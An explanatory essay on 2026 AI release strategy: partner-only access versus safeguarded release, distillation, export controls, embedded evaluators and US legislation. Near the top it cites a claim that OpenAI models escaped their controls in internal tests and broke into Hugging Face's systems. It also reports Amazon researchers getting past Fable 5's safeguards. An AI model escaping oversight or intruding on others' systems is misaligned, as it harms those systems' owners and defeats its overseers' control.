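An AI company that keeps a model to itself stops rivals from copying it and opponents from practising against it. But the company earns nothing from customers for that model, and outsiders have to guess what it can do. Companies have two options between secrecy and giving a model away, and Anthropic tried both within about two months in 2026.

| Choice | Who sees the outputs | What the owner can take back | Example from 2026 |
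|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The company's staff | Everything, unless something escapes | OpenAI's models under test |
| Access for selected partners | A limited number of organisations | Access, but not the outputs partners already have | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Release with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Access, but not the outputs customers already have | Claude Fable 5 |
| Open release | Anyone, on their own computers | Nothing | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

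A model kept inside a company can still affect outsiders. Hansen (2026) writes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that in July 2026, OpenAI models got past their controls during internal tests and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

### From selected partners to everyone

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but offered it only through Project Glasswing, which gave defenders of important software a head start. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access, according to Anthropic. The company published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published one for a model it was not releasing commercially.

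On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, presumably because the capability could leak from any organisation with access.

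In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. It had been working on them for months, but the two statements are still hard to reconcile.

Anthropic had released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted, and offered Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers that passed suspected distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the others Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5. In the tests described in Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

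The company was therefore holding back particular skills and selling the rest of the model. This works only to the extent that the classifiers can separate those skills from everything else. Mythos Preview's hacking ability apparently came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a rival that trained on Fable 5's ordinary programming answers might gain some of the withheld ability, though no published test has measured how much.

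### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

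The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government also had the Amazon report, and it lifted the controls on 30 June.

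Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but wrongly flagged routine coding requests more often. Customers lost the model for over two weeks, and it was slightly less useful when it returned, all because of an ability that weaker models already had.

The episode also showed that a company can withdraw a model offered through an API within hours, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. Anthropic has kept separate restricted and public versions since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest restricted version, which security teams and life scientists can apply to use. The public version, Fable 5.2, has the same underlying model.

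### The case for holding back

A company can release a withheld model at any time, but after releasing it, the company cannot retrieve answers that customers have saved. When the company does not know how dangerous a model is, waiting lets it learn more before deciding whether to release it.

A copied capability may also lack the controls on the original. Anthropic gave this as one reason why distillation is one of the dangers Fable 5's classifiers look for, since a rival could release similar abilities without appropriate safeguards. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, raises the same concern, along with military use of the copied abilities. Most experiments on this have used small models, and in several, distillation weakened refusals.

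Holding back also gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse. Until then, Glasswing partners could look for flaws with a tool that most attackers lacked.

The value of this time, and of any further months of secrecy, depends on how quickly people fix the flaws they find. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and in November it still knew of no patch for most of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

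### The case for release

The first argument for release is that Glasswing reached few defenders. In June, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. Small companies outside the programme had to defend themselves with weaker models, and one AI company decided who got in.

Safeguards also deprive honest users of useful abilities. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of their drug design work about ten times faster.

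There is also a commercial argument. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that the API was a fundamental product that no leading lab would risk giving up soon. He saw one alternative, offering the best models only inside a company's own products, and thought that competition from cheap Chinese models might push some companies that way. Anthropic's behaviour since then mostly supports his prediction. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale for two months while selling its other models, then offered Fable 5 through the API at less than half Mythos Preview's price.

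Customers who cannot get an American model may choose a Chinese one. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers wanted. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models.

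The report recommends both building an American alternative and punishing illicit extraction. These aims conflict if the alternative is open-weight, because Chinese companies could download it, examine it and train on its answers without opening fraudulent accounts.

### What outsiders can examine

People who cannot use a model have to trust its owner's description of it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

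AI companies have responded by giving a few outsiders internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. METR's six researchers got company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

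Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its assessments. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site *InternetUA*.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

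In September, after Anthropic had promised this access but before it announced the terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the industry. METR itself acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The terms announced in October protect what METR publishes, but Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority. Anthropic compared METR's researchers to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but banks cannot dismiss those examiners.

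Embedded evaluators can learn things customers cannot, such as how a company trained a model and what went wrong in its tests. But other researchers cannot repeat an evaluation of a model they cannot run. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

General release brings in far more testers. Outside organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet the government learned of the Amazon report within three days of it. The weakness the report described was minor, and Amazon was a Glasswing partner rather than an ordinary customer. Still, the case shows that extensive private testing can miss weaknesses.

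### How long would rivals need?

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon rivals would match a model on their own, and how much sooner they could do it by using its outputs. Suppose a rival would need eight months from now on its own, but only five months from the model's release if it trained on the model's outputs. The rival would then catch up in five months if the owner released the model immediately, and in seven if the owner waited two months.

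If the owner waits three months, the rival needs eight. Waiting longer gains nothing against this rival, because it will have caught up on its own after eight months anyway. In general, if the rival needs R months alone and C months with the model's answers, and the owner delays release by D months, the rival catches up after

min(R, D + C)

months. The longest useful delay is therefore R − C, the time that copying saves. If copying saves only a few weeks, withholding a model for longer than that to prevent distillation achieves nothing. A longer delay can still stop criminals from using the model itself, but only until they can get something equally good elsewhere.

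For cybersecurity, there is some evidence about R. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which roughly fits Anthropic's forecast for its competitors. The ability also spread quickly through Anthropic's own products. On one cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5, from the class below Mythos, scored 67.6% without its safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of the same name, but the two companies used different tasks, so the scores cannot show whether OpenAI had caught up.

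There is much less evidence about how much time copying saves. Lambert and Epoch AI have each judged how much it helps the Chinese labs, but neither judgement converts directly into months. If Anthropic had offered models of this class only to selected partners, rivals' progress since April would show how fast they could advance without copying them. But Fable 5 has been on public sale for most of that time, so rivals may have learned from its answers.

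### American rules and proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on unauthorised distillation or on approval before release.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Invites developers to show the government their models before release | In force since 2 June |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identifies foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities and allows sanctions | House committee approved it in April |
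| Bill on distillation guidance | Has NIST, the standards agency, help companies defend themselves | Sponsors announced it in October |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | In Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets up evaluations and lets the government block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | In Congress, revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and sets safety standards | Discussion draft |

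The Model Theft Act has advanced furthest. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The text published by U.S. Congress covers closed-source models, so it would not protect an open-weight model that its developer lets anyone use.

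Hansen was still urging lawmakers to pass the bill in mid-November, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. Maldonado supported its aim but wanted changes so that it would not discourage legitimate research. Academics and small developers also train models on the answers of commercial models. Lambert noted that many of them used to worry about breaking the companies' terms, but that nobody had acted against them.

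LawAI questions whether distillation is theft. The owner still has its model, and the copier has only answers that the owner's servers sent it, though often to a fraudulent account. Sanctions may not depend on whether it is theft. The Commerce Department could put the companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them, but Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not done so over distillation by October. The October bill takes a milder approach. One of its sponsors told CyberScoop that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

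Three other bills concern the release of models, whether or not anyone copies them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than any of the estimates of Mythos Preview's lead. Rivals would probably have similar abilities by then.

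The White House is also acting without Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### A review process for models

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws it finds or keep them secret. The closest equivalent for AI models is the order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

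In the equities process, the government makes the final decision because it finds or buys the secret flaws itself. Under the order, that decision belongs to the company, which owns its model and can ignore the procedure because participation is voluntary and the order rules out a mandatory licence.

Disclosing a flaw lets the software's maker fix it, but releasing a model lets more people use it, including attackers. The equities process's reason for favouring disclosure therefore doesn't apply to models. It does apply to the flaws that models find, and the order creates a clearinghouse to help companies and agencies check these flaws and distribute patches.

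The questions from the equities process would suit models better. Its board asks how likely others are to find a flaw. A board reviewing a model could similarly ask how soon rivals will match it and whether defenders would use the time gained by holding it back. The order requires agencies to assess a model's hacking abilities but mentions neither question.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to stop the release of Fable 5 anyway. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would in effect turn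 the administration's current approach into a formal licensing system.

The equities process and the order also make it hard for the public to check for conflicts of interest. The NSA exploits software flaws as well as helping to defend against them, and its director decides which models the order covers. The public cannot see how agencies vote on secret flaws. The tests for AI models are classified, so it will also be hard to tell whether the NSA is judging a model as a danger to American computers or as a tool for its own work.
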